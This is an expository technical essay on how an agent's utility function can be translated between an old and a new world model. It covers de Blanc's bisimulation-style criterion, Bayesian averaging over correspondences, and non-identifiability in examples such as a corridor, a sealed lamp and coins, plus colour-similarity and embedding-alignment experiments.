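# Translating a utility function when several correspondences between world models fit the data equally well

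## How a utility function is carried from one world model to another

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goals refer to a model of the world that it no longer believes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as the case where things we value turn out to be missing from our better models. To act on its goals, the agent must first translate them into its new model, which requires a map between the states of the two models. Evidence usually determines the map, but sometimes several maps predict every possible observation equally well. What the agent ends up wanting may then depend on the beliefs it started with.

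*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the website Arbital, gives an example. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Carbon atoms are basic objects in the machine's model, and its utility function counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Experiments then reveal that atoms have nuclei. Common sense suggests that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and that the machine should count those nuclei instead. The article calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it.

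A machine that can only consider universes made of classical atoms explains the new experiments by supposing that a gigantic computer, built of such atoms, simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. It then tries to make diamond in the world outside the simulation. Even common sense doesn't settle how to treat carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, because nothing in the old utility function determines whether it counts as carbon.

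### States, utilities and the map between them

A world model, or ontology, is a set of possible states with rules for how actions change the state and what the agent observes in each state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise uses hidden state, the formation of observations, and dynamics that depend on the agent's actions. A utility function assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. A correspondence, written φ, maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states.

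The first formal treatment to work with here is that of Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He restricts himself to finite state models. At each step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a hidden state that depends (with some randomness) on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on the current state. Two kinds of table describe such a model completely:

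- a transition matrix T(x) for each action x, whose column j lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent does x in state j;
- an output matrix A, whose column j lists the probabilities of the observations in state j.

The sets of actions and observations stay the same when the model changes, because de Blanc treats them as facts about the agent's body. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

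In this setting φ is a matrix too, with a row for each old state and a column for each new state. The entry φ_ij is the probability with which new state j counts as old state i, so every column adds up to one. The translated utility is then an average of old utilities:

U'(j) = Σ_i U(i) φ_ij

A new state that counts half as an old state worth 1 and half as an old state worth 0 gets a utility of 0.5. The map goes from new states to old ones because the agent now plans in the new model and needs a utility for every state it might reach there.

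A designer could instead define the goal on the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designer cares about. The designer could also describe the goal and have the agent search its learned model for whatever fits the description. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes this second approach, with examples such as a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and concedes that the description may not match any variable in the learned model.

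A state-by-state map can't fail in quite that way, because any table of non-negative numbers whose columns each add up to one is a φ. Some φ therefore always exists, but a good one may not, and if it does, we still need a way to identify it. On the question of existence, *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's hidden variables are a function of another's.

### De Blanc's criterion

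De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their states preserves all transitions and observations, φ should be such a matching. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

The second condition seems to have little practical use, since an agent has no reason to swap its model for an exact copy, and de Blanc keeps it mainly as a special case of the third. He argues for the third on the grounds that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other. This seems optimistic, because two theories can agree on a great many measurements while sharing very little structure. In his own opening example, an agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics and finds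 no clearly defined atoms in the new model.

To measure how close φ is to an isomorphism, he introduces a second matrix that maps old states to new ones. He "fancifully" calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. He adapts the idea of bisimulation from computer science, requiring that each model be able to stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ should be close to T₁(x). The same should hold in the other direction, starting from an old state. The models' observations should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

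"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

It measures how much worse, on average, a forecaster does by predicting with q when outcomes really follow p, where the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. When p puts all its weight on one outcome, the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that q gave to that outcome: zero for full confidence, about 0.69 for a half (with natural logarithms), infinite if q ruled the outcome out. De Blanc compares matrices column by column and adds up the divergences, with the models' own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

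Σ_x D(T₁(x) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula above differs slightly from the one he prints. In the paper, the two output terms are φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹, each with an extra factor on the left, and the dimensions don't fit. The rows of A₀φ are observations, while φ⁻¹ can only act on a matrix whose rows are old states. The version above follows his text, where he says A₀φ should be close to A₁.

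In a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that the choice of this divergence was unexplained and noted that the divergence isn't symmetric. Another thought the search for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature" because a change of ontology involves so many philosophical problems. De Blanc would probably agree with part of the second objection, since he calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. The first objection has a partial answer that depends on the details of his example.

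### The corridor

The agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still go to the right end. Less plausibly, it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected.

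He looked for the best φ by hill climbing: start from random numbers, keep making small changes that improve the score, and stop when no small change helps. The search ended in several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
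| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells map to the old end cells, their neighbours map to the neighbours of the old ends, and the middle cell splits almost evenly between the two old interior cells. Since U is 1 only for old cell 4, the translated utility is the bottom row, which is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the translation preserves the original goal.

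The middle cell is split between old cells 2 and 3 because, with the φ⁻¹ that de Blanc reports, counting it wholly as either one would make the divergence infinite. Suppose it counted wholly as old cell 2. A step left from old cell 2 leads to the left end, which φ⁻¹ carries back to new cell 1. In the five-cell corridor, a step left from the middle leads to new cell 2, so the translated prediction would give zero probability to what happens. If the middle cell counted wholly as old cell 3, a step right would fail in the same way. Splitting the cell keeps both penalties finite, though not small. By de Blanc's matrices, the translated prediction for a step left from the middle gives new cell 2 a probability of 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.355.

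The example is also relevant to the complaint about asymmetry, because only de Blanc's direction of the divergence can rank the candidates for φ here. Every move in the corridor is deterministic, so with the arguments swapped, any imperfect translated prediction would make the divergence infinite. No φ can make every prediction perfect, because a step left in the new corridor has four possible destinations and the old model's matrix for the same step has only three, so the product φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ has too low a rank to reproduce T₁(x). Every φ would therefore have an infinite divergence.

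He notes that φφ⁻¹ is close to the identity matrix, so going from the old model to the new one and back loses little. (One printed entry is 0.137, but multiplying his matrices gives 0.001, which also makes that column add up to one.) He claims the same for φ⁻¹φ, but this overstates how close it is. Its entry for the middle cell is 0.276, so going from that cell to the old model and back ends in a different cell about 72% of the time.

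The success with the goal proves less than it appears to, because the right end has its own observation. If A₀φ equals A₁ exactly, new cell 5 must map to old cell 4 and no other new cell can have any weight on it, whatever the transition terms contribute. Matching observations would therefore have carried this goal over without any simulation. A goal about the interior is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same φ would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.503, and de Blanc's intuitions about the corridor can't be used to check this answer.

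### Probabilities over maps

De Blanc's method returns a single map φ. An agent could instead hold a probability distribution over candidate maps and update it on evidence. Daniel Dewey's closely related 2011 proposal, quoted in LessWrong's wiki entry *Value learning*, gives the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each. Each φ turns the old U into one utility function on the new states, so a distribution over maps yields such a pool.

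The Bayesian version starts with a prior P(φ), which expresses how plausible the agent finds each map before the data D come in. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(φ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) P(φ)

All the difficulty is in the likelihood P(D | φ), since it isn't obvious what it would mean for a translation to be confirmed by an observation. One answer is predictive. Suppose that the agent is in new state j, performs actions a₁ … a_k and observes o₁ … o_k. It can translate j into the old model and look up how probable the old model made that result:

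P(o₁ … o_k | a₁ … a_k, j, φ) = Σ_i φ_ij P₀(o₁ … o_k | i, a₁ … a_k)

A map does well by this predictive likelihood if the old model, read through it, anticipates what the agent sees.

The other answer is structural fit, meaning how well the dynamics of the two models match under the map. De Blanc's transition terms measure this. An agent that has both models can compute it without any observations beyond those that led it to the new model. To use structural fit in Bayes' rule, the agent would have to convert the misfit into a weight, such as exp(−λ × misfit), and no observation determines λ. It therefore seems more accurate to count structural fit as part of the prior.

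In the corridor the two scores can come apart. Let the middle cell count as old cell 2 with probability p and as old cell 3 with probability 1 − p. Assume that the agent knows when it is in the middle cell, treats every visit as a fresh draw from φ, and scores only the next observation. A step left from the middle shows neither end. The old model gives that observation probability 0 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3, so each step left multiplies the likelihood by 1 − p. Each step right multiplies it by p. After a steps left and b steps right the likelihood is

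(1 − p)^a p^b

which peaks at p = b/(a + b). An agent that mostly happens to step left from the middle will conclude that the middle cell is mostly old cell 3. Its walking habits have leaked into its values, which is hard to defend. De Blanc's criterion has no such leak, because each action enters the sum once however often the agent performs it.

This problem arises because no value of p makes the old model right about both steps. It gets worse with longer walks. An agent that starts in the middle of five cells and moves left, right and right again sees neither end after any of the three moves, and no starting cell in the old corridor could produce that sequence. Every φ would then have a likelihood of zero, so the agent would have to allow for some noise in the old model or score one step at a time, as above.

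### Only the average map matters

A distribution over matrices sounds like an unwieldy thing to plan with. For expected utility, the agent needs only its mean. The derivation assumes that the new model alone determines how likely each plan is to lead to each new state, so that φ translates states and has no effect on what happens. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs about φ stay put while the plan runs. For a given φ, the expected utility of a plan is then

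Σ_j P(j | plan) Σ_i U(i) φ_ij

Each φ_ij enters this expression linearly, so averaging the whole expression over the posterior is the same as replacing each φ_ij by its posterior mean. The translated utility becomes

U'(j) = Σ_i U(i) E[φ_ij | D]

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved a result of the same form for a different problem, in which a learner watches an expert act and infers the expert's goal. The learner ends up with a distribution over reward functions, each of which plays the part of U. They showed that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the mean reward function. The proof uses the same linearity. When a policy and the dynamics are fixed, the policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights don't depend on which reward function is the true one.

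An agent that is certain the middle cell is an even blend of two old cells has the same utilities as an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be entirely one or entirely the other. Despite their different beliefs, the two agents will rank plans the same way as long as neither expects to learn more. If new evidence might arrive midway through a plan, the spread of the posterior matters, because the second agent could have a reason to wait for that evidence.

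The formula also counts against adopting only the most probable map. Ramachandran and Amir argue similarly that when a posterior over rewards has several peaks, the mean represents it better than the highest peak does. An agent with 51 per cent on one map and 49 per cent on another would ignore nearly half of its probability if it used only the first. The agent could also have preferences about the shape of U', such as for smoothness, but those would be a further input that neither the data nor the old utility function supplies.

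In the ordinary case, the posterior concentrates on one map and the choice of prior soon stops mattering. In the middle-cell example, suppose two agents step left and right equally often. The first starts with all values of p equally likely, so its mean is 0.5. The second starts as if it had already taken eight steps right, so its mean is 0.9. If both want to stand in the second cell from the left, those means are the utilities they give the middle cell. After ten steps each way, the first agent's mean is still 0.5 and the second's has fallen to 0.633. After a thousand each way, the second's is 0.502, and both posteriors have a standard deviation of about 0.011. The agents now have nearly the same utility function because different values of p give the next observation different probabilities, so enough steps will distinguish any two values.

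## When two correspondences make the same predictions

More data can't always bring two agents together as it did in the corridor, because some pairs of correspondences give every possible observation the same probability. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution over the data. Equivalent values form classes, and a quantity is identified if it takes the same value throughout each class. Here the parameter is the correspondence φ. The correspondences that fit equally well form a ridge, along which the likelihood is flat.

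### Three grades of agreement

Two correspondences can agree more or less thoroughly, and this determines whether the tie between them will last:

- They may give the same probability to the data the agent has collected so far. The next observation could break this tie.
- They may give the same probability to every sequence of observations that could follow any sequence of actions open to the agent. No experiment will ever break this tie.
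- They may agree on all possible data and also match the dynamics of the two models equally well, so that a structural criterion like de Blanc's gives them the same score.

If two correspondences fit all possible data equally well, the tie is permanent only for an agent with fixed actions and sensors. A new instrument could break the tie, provided the old model gives probabilities for what the instrument would show.

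Models with different inner workings can make the same predictions. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup compare bisimulation, the idea behind de Blanc's criterion, with trace equivalence. Trace equivalence requires only that two states give every observation sequence the same probability under every action sequence. In one of their examples, two starting states both lead to the rewards 0, 1, 1, 1 … half the time and to 0, 1, 2, 2 … the other half. From one state the random choice happens on the first step, and from the other it happens on the second. An observer who sees only the rewards can't tell the two states apart, but they aren't bisimilar.

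Castro and colleagues also define a version of bisimulation for beliefs (probability distributions over hidden states) and prove that it coincides with trace equivalence. If de Blanc had required only beliefs to match in this sense, structural fit would have added nothing to predictive fit. His criterion is stricter than predictive fit because it compares hidden states directly.

An exact structural match guarantees equal predictions, but an approximate match guarantees less the further ahead the agent looks. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) shows that if two states match to within ε, their probabilities for a sequence of k + 1 observations can differ by as much as 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 0.01, this limit first exceeds one half at k = 69.

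### The test matrix

A single table, the test matrix W, contains everything needed to compare two correspondences on all possible data. A test is a sequence of actions followed by a possible sequence of observations. Its probability in a given state is the chance of those observations if the agent performs those actions from that state. W lists these probabilities for the old model, with a row for each test and a column for each old state. The trivial test, which has no actions and always succeeds, has a row of ones. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) uses the same table with rows and columns exchanged, as part of a theory that replaces hidden states with predictions.

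W has infinitely many rows, but with n old states its rank is at most n, and the rows for tests of up to n − 1 actions span all the others. Adding a given action and observation to the front of a test applies a fixed linear map to its row. So if lengthening all the tests by one step adds nothing to the span of their rows, further lengthening won't either. The span starts with one dimension, from the trivial test, so it can grow at most n − 1 times.

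Now suppose that the agent runs a series of trials. In trial m it starts in new state j_m, performs some actions and records what it sees, which amounts to the success of some test t_m. As in the corridor, assume that it knows the starting state and that each trial is a fresh draw from φ. The likelihood is then

P(D | φ) = Π_m (Wφ)[t_m, j_m], where (Wφ)[t, j] = Σ_i W_ti φ_ij

The correspondence enters only through the product Wφ. If two correspondences have the same Wφ, they tie on all possible data. If their products differ, they disagree about some test, and enough trials of that test will separate them. The ridge through φ is therefore the set of all φ′ with non-negative entries and columns adding up to one for which

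Wφ′ = Wφ

If two correspondences satisfy this equation, so does every weighted average of them. A ridge in the predictive likelihood is therefore a continuous region. A few separate points can tie only once the agent also considers structure.

If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, the equation forces φ′ to equal φ and there is no ridge. So a ridge requires two different probability distributions over old states that give every test the same probability. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related rank condition in recovering hidden-state models from data, because the condition ensures that different distributions over states produce different distributions over observations.

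Checking for a ridge is routine linear algebra when both models are given. Finding out whether some entirely different model would make the same predictions is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) studies this problem for hidden Markov models, which have hidden states but no actions. Zubia and Jansen prove that the problem is coNP-hard for some simple families, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

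Full column rank determines the map between two models, but not which models to use. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct two three-state models that make identical predictions under every action sequence, although both have test matrices of full column rank. In each model, two states give the same immediate readings. In the first model, one action moves the system from these states to the left end with probabilities 0.5 and 0. In the second, the probabilities calculated from their matrices are 0.475 and 0, so the models aren't relabelled copies of each other. Shaw and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity hinders setting goals on particular hidden states.

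Their conclusion needs a qualification when the goal is already written on the states of the first model. The matrix that converts the first model into the second is itself a correspondence. It maps one state of the second model to a mixture of 95 per cent one state of the first and 5 per cent another. Because W has full column rank, no other correspondence fits, so the goal can be translated in only one way. The problem arises when a designer waits until the agent has learned a model and then writes a goal on its third hidden state, since that state could belong to either model.

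### Beliefs that don't vary enough

An agent often doesn't know which new state it is in and has only a belief b over the new states. The predicted probability of a test is then an entry of Wφb. If the columns of a matrix B are the beliefs from which the agent has run trials, the data constrain only WφB. When B has as many linearly independent columns as there are new states, WφB determines Wφ, so the data constrain φ as much as they would if the agent knew its state. Otherwise, more correspondences fit the data equally well.

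For example, suppose an agent always considers new states 1 and 2 equally likely. Its data then constrain only the average of the two columns of φ. Matching state 1 to old state A and state 2 to old state B therefore fits the data exactly as well as the reverse, even if a single observation would distinguish A from B in the old model.

The assumption is safer in some environments than in others. Singh and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a system into a given hidden state with certainty. The assumption doesn't require this, because uncertain beliefs are sufficient if they differ in enough directions. Zhang and colleagues derive the variation they need from conditions on behaviour and dynamics, including that the agent keeps trying every action and returning to every state. In the next two examples, the agent knows its new state at the start of each trial, so any ridge comes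 only from the old model.

### The sealed lamp

A sealed box contains a lamp. The old model has two states, on and off, and two actions: wait, which changes nothing, and toggle, which switches between the states. The agent's only sensor always gives the same reading. The new model has the same form, with states 1 and 2. Two numbers determine a correspondence: the probability p that state 1 counts as on, and the probability q that state 2 does.

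Every correspondence fits under the predictive likelihood. From either old state, a test that lists only the usual reading has probability 1, and any other test that includes an observation has probability 0. The two columns of W are therefore identical, so its rank is one and the ridge contains every p and q between 0 and 1. In *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy*, Allahverdyan (2020) studies models of this kind, in which the parameters could be determined from the hidden variables but not from the visible ones. The lamp is an example of what he considers the most acute case, in which the distribution of the data doesn't depend on the parameters at all.

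Structural fit is much stricter. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, waits there and translates back, it should end up where it started. De Blanc's criterion therefore requires both φ⁻¹φ and φφ⁻¹ to be the identity matrix. Two non-negative matrices whose columns add up to one can be inverses of each other only if both are permutations. That leaves the identity (p = 1, q = 0) and the swap (p = 0, q = 1). Both have a misfit of zero, since toggling exchanges the two states whichever one counts as on.

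The even blend, with p and q both at 0.5, does badly by comparison. Its translated predictions give the right destination an average probability of at most one half, so the lowest achievable misfit over two actions, two starting states and two directions of translation is 8 log 2, or about 5.55. The even blend therefore ties with the identity only in predictions, whereas the swap also ties with it in structure.

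In Zubia and Jansen's terms, structural fit makes the identity locally but not globally unique. No nearby correspondence fits as well, but a distant one, the swap, does. This is awkward for a hill-climbing search like de Blanc's. A run that starts close to the identity can end there with a perfect score, and you could not tell from that score that another run could end at the swap.

The swap no longer fits if we replace toggle with an action called "switch on", which leads from either state to on in the old model and to state 1 in the new model. The swap counts state 1 as off and state 2 as on, so it translates the old model's prediction to state 2, whereas the new model predicts state 1. The translated prediction gives probability zero to the new model's outcome, so the misfit is infinite, and only the identity still fits perfectly.

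The sensor still gives the same reading after every action, W still has rank one, and every p and q still fits. Structural fit breaks the tie because switch on leads to state 1 in the new model, but the agent can't have learned this from the sensor. A new model in which both actions did nothing would have predicted the readings just as well. If the agent has good reasons for believing that switch on leads to state 1, such as experience with other switches, it is reasonable to let them affect the translation, but the translation is only as reliable as those reasons.

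### The coin

In the lamp example the two old states make the same predictions. A ridge can also arise when every old state predicts something different. Suppose that the old model has three kinds of coin: two-headed, two-tailed and fair. Part of its test matrix is:

| Test | Two-headed | Two-tailed | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One toss, heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One toss, tails | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
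| Two tosses, both heads | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

If each coin allows only one toss, the agent can use only the first three rows. In those rows, the fair coin's column is the average of the other two, so the rank is two. A fair coin and an even mixture of the trick coins therefore lead to the same prediction. Comparing old states in pairs would miss this, because no two kinds of coin have the same probability of heads.

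Now consider a new state in which a coin shows heads half of the time on a single toss. Its column of φ has to give the two trick coins equal weight, so every column of the form

(a, a, 1 − 2a), with a from 0 to 0.5

fits perfectly. At a = 0 the coin is fair. At a = 0.5 it is certainly a trick coin, equally likely to be either. A million single tosses, each with a fresh coin, would leave a as undetermined as before.

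If the agent can toss the same coin twice, the fourth row becomes available and W has full column rank. The probability of two heads is 0.25 + a/2, which is 0.25 for a = 0 and 0.5 for a = 0.5. An agent that sees two heads in 30 per cent of its trials can conclude that a is about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues give a quick test for whether a sequence of actions could be enough, which is that it must have at least as many possible results as there are hidden states. Two tosses pass, with four possible results for three kinds of coin, but one toss fails because it has only two.

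The two correspondences will always make the same predictions if a second toss is impossible, for example because a machine destroys each coin after one toss. If the agent could toss a coin again but never does, the tie ends if the agent changes that habit.

The length of the ridge depends on the new state. If its coin shows heads 90 per cent of the time, the weight on fair can only be between 0 and 0.2. If it shows heads every time, the column has to be (1, 0, 0), because any weight on the other coins would make tails possible. So if W lacks full column rank, a ridge is possible but not guaranteed for every new state.

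De Blanc's criterion breaks the coin's tie, but it rules out the most natural reading, that the coin is fair. Suppose the agent can also wait, which leaves the coin as it is. The new model has only one state for an untossed coin, so φ⁻¹ has to send all three kinds of coin to it, and φ sends it back as (a, a, 1 − 2a). The translated model then predicts that after a wait, a two-headed coin will still be two-headed with probability a, a two-tailed coin will still be two-tailed with probability a, and a fair coin will still be fair with probability 1 − 2a. This adds −2 log a − log(1 − 2a) to the misfit, and no other term depends on a. The misfit is smallest at a = 1/3 and infinite at a = 0, which is the fair reading. This happens because the criterion requires each old kind of coin to stay the same when translated into the new model and back, although the new model doesn't distinguish them and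 no toss supports that requirement.

### Ties that are almost exact

Allahverdyan argues that exact ties matter outside small examples. He says that almost any model becomes unidentifiable once it has enough unknown parameters, and that a likelihood that is nearly flat in some direction is, in practice, no different from one that is exactly flat.

Suppose the sealed lamp leaks a little light, so that a two-valued sensor reads bright with probability 0.501 when the lamp is on and 0.499 when it is off. W now has full column rank and there is no ridge, but the agent would need about 250,000 readings from one new state before the gap between the identity and the swap reached two standard deviations. Larger models can require far more data. Zhang and colleagues describe models that meet their rank condition but still can't be learned without a number of observations exponential in the number of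 hidden states, because past observations barely separate some of those states. Enough data would eventually break such ties, but perhaps too late to help the agent.

### Automorphisms

An automorphism is a relabelling of a model's states that leaves all its transitions and observations unchanged. The lamp with its toggle has one, which swaps on and off. Whenever an automorphism of the old model moves a state i to a different state k, every test must have the same probability from both states, because the relabelling preserves the transitions and observations that determine it. Columns i and k of W are therefore identical, so W does not have full column rank.

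An automorphism also produces ties in structure. Let S be the permutation matrix of the relabelling. Replacing φ with Sφ, and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹S⁻¹, leaves every term of de Blanc's criterion unchanged. Any other criterion that satisfies his first condition, that labels shouldn't matter, must also give φ and Sφ the same score. It could avoid choosing between them only by selecting a correspondence that the relabelling leaves unchanged, which must divide its weight equally between the states that the relabelling exchanges. For the lamp, that is the even blend, which scores 5.55 on de Blanc's criterion.

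Ridges can also arise without automorphisms. The three kinds of coin have no automorphism, because each gives heads a different probability. The lamp with "switch on" in place of "toggle" has none either. In both cases W still lacks full column rank.

Automorphisms are also easy to confuse with the arbitrary naming of hidden states. Zhang and colleagues can recover a model only up to a permutation of its states, so someone whose reward is tied to named states must first work out which recovered state is which. They suggest matching states by their signatures, such as distinctive sensor readings or patterns of movement. This works when the signatures differ, but it can't distinguish states that an automorphism exchanges, because their signatures are identical.

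De Blanc's corridor doesn't have this problem, even though it looks symmetric. Reflecting it swaps left steps with right steps and the left-end reading with the right-end reading. De Blanc treats actions and readings as fixed, so the reflection isn't an automorphism. An agent that takes two steps right can see neither end both times only if it started in old cell 1, and can see neither end and then the right end only if it started in old cell 2. The mirror-image tests single out cells 4 and 3. The rows for these four tests already give the test matrix W full column rank, which confirms that there is no ridge.

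The corridor would lose this protection if the agent's only action were a step in a random direction and its sensor showed only whether it was at an end. Reflection would then be an automorphism, and cells 1 and 4 would have identical columns in W, as would cells 2 and 3. Neither the data nor the structure of the two models would determine which end of the longer corridor corresponded to the old right end.

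## Experiments that match two representations by structure alone

The sealed lamp and the coin show that ridges can exist, but not how common they are in real systems. Some experiments in psychology and machine learning give a partial answer. The researchers take two structures whose items they could pair by label, hide the labels, and search for a map using only the relations inside each structure. Then they check the map against the labels. No experiment of this kind translates a utility function, so this work is evidence only about whether structure is enough to determine a map.

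### Matching colours without their names

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked people to rate how dissimilar two colours looked. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. The final sample had 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled ratings in groups of 128 people. They used each group's ratings to place the colours in a 20-dimensional space, and the distances between colours gave a table of dissimilarities, D for one group and D′ for another.

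They matched the tables by Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. This method looks for a plan Γ, where Γ_ik is the weight connecting colour i in the first group to colour k in the second, and every colour has the same total weight. The best plan minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

summed over all i, j, k and l. The sum is small if, whenever the plan sends i to k and j to l, the distance from i to j is close to the distance from k to l. Multiplied by 93, Γ has columns that add up to one, so it has the form of a correspondence φ. The criterion resembles de Blanc's transition terms, with distances in place of transitions, and has nothing like his observation terms.

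Like de Blanc's hill climbing, the search can get stuck in a local optimum. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times for each pair of groups and kept the plan with the lowest cost. They then checked whether each colour's largest weights fell on the same colour in the other group. These are the averages over 20 random draws of groups:

| Groups compared | Same colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
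|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Two tables can correlate well and still fail to match. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared typical people's ratings of the same colours with ratings from two language models and with distances in LAB, a standard colour space. GPT-4 matched on 91.4 per cent of the colours, GPT-3.5 on 11.8 per cent and LAB on 4.3 per cent. Yet LAB's correlation with the human ratings (0.71) was higher than GPT-3.5's (0.62). A correlation measures how well the map given by the labels fits, not whether other maps fit as well or better.

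### Could everyone's colours be inverted?

In a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, although both call the tomato red. Similarity ratings could not reveal this difference if the colour space were symmetric. If a rearrangement s of the colours leaves every distance in D′ unchanged, it is an automorphism of the table, and matching each colour i to s(i) fits exactly as well as matching it to itself. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle have 24 such rearrangements, including a half turn that exchanges each hue with its opposite.

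The matching rates allow a rough check for such a symmetry. If a symmetry moved most colours far from their original positions, noise in the ratings would determine which match was found, and about half of the draws would be inverted. An inverted draw would put hardly any colour in its own top five, so the average top-five rate would be near 50 per cent. For typical groups it was 94 per cent, and Kawakita and colleagues report that every draw was well above chance, so it seems that none was inverted. With an exact symmetry and independent draws, the chance of no inversions would be about one in a million. The draws weren't fully independent because they reused participants, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a large symmetry.

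This check can't rule out a symmetry that only swaps a few similar colours. The asymmetry might also come partly from the choice of colours, since an uneven sample from a symmetric space is usually asymmetric. The result concerns group averages, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person to match individuals.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects that two people could see every colour differently while the relations among their colours stayed the same. Kawakita and colleagues largely concede this, since they treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for shared experience. The objection doesn't affect the narrower finding that the structure of these ratings is irregular enough to favour one map.

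Matching typical groups to colour-blind ones seems to have failed because their structures differ, not because several matchings fit equally well. Each kind of group could be matched with others of its own kind, so neither structure has a large symmetry. But reddish and greenish colours are close together for colour-blind participants and far apart for typical ones, and even the best plan fit consistently worse between the two kinds of group than within either. An agent that changes to a very different model could make the same mistake, because a map that fits better than all the others may still pair up the wrong states.

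A match can also succeed only at a coarse level. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* uses the same method to compare judgements of how materials look with verbal descriptions of them, and reports that the two structures matched on broad categories but not on individual items.

### Translating between text embeddings

Text embeddings are a much larger test case. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but separately trained models use incompatible coordinates. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a neural network called vec2vec to translate from one model's coordinates to another's. It learned from a million passages per model, with no passage in common. Its training mainly rewarded three things:

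- translated points should be distributed like the target model's own points;
- translating a point there and back should return it to where it started;
- the similarities between points should survive translation.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on new texts in batches of 8,192. They counted a translation as correct if the nearest target point in the batch belonged to the same text. Between models with different architectures, vec2vec was right for 82 to 100 per cent of texts. Gromov-Wasserstein matching was right for about 0 per cent, even though it had the advantage of seeing the candidate targets. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that several correspondences fit equally well, because a better method may find the right one.

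The method's accuracy ranged from about zero to 72 per cent with CLIP, a model trained partly on images. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy was 100 per cent for some pairs of models and 1 per cent for others. The method needs a lot of data. For one pair, cutting one side's sample from a million points to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1 per cent.

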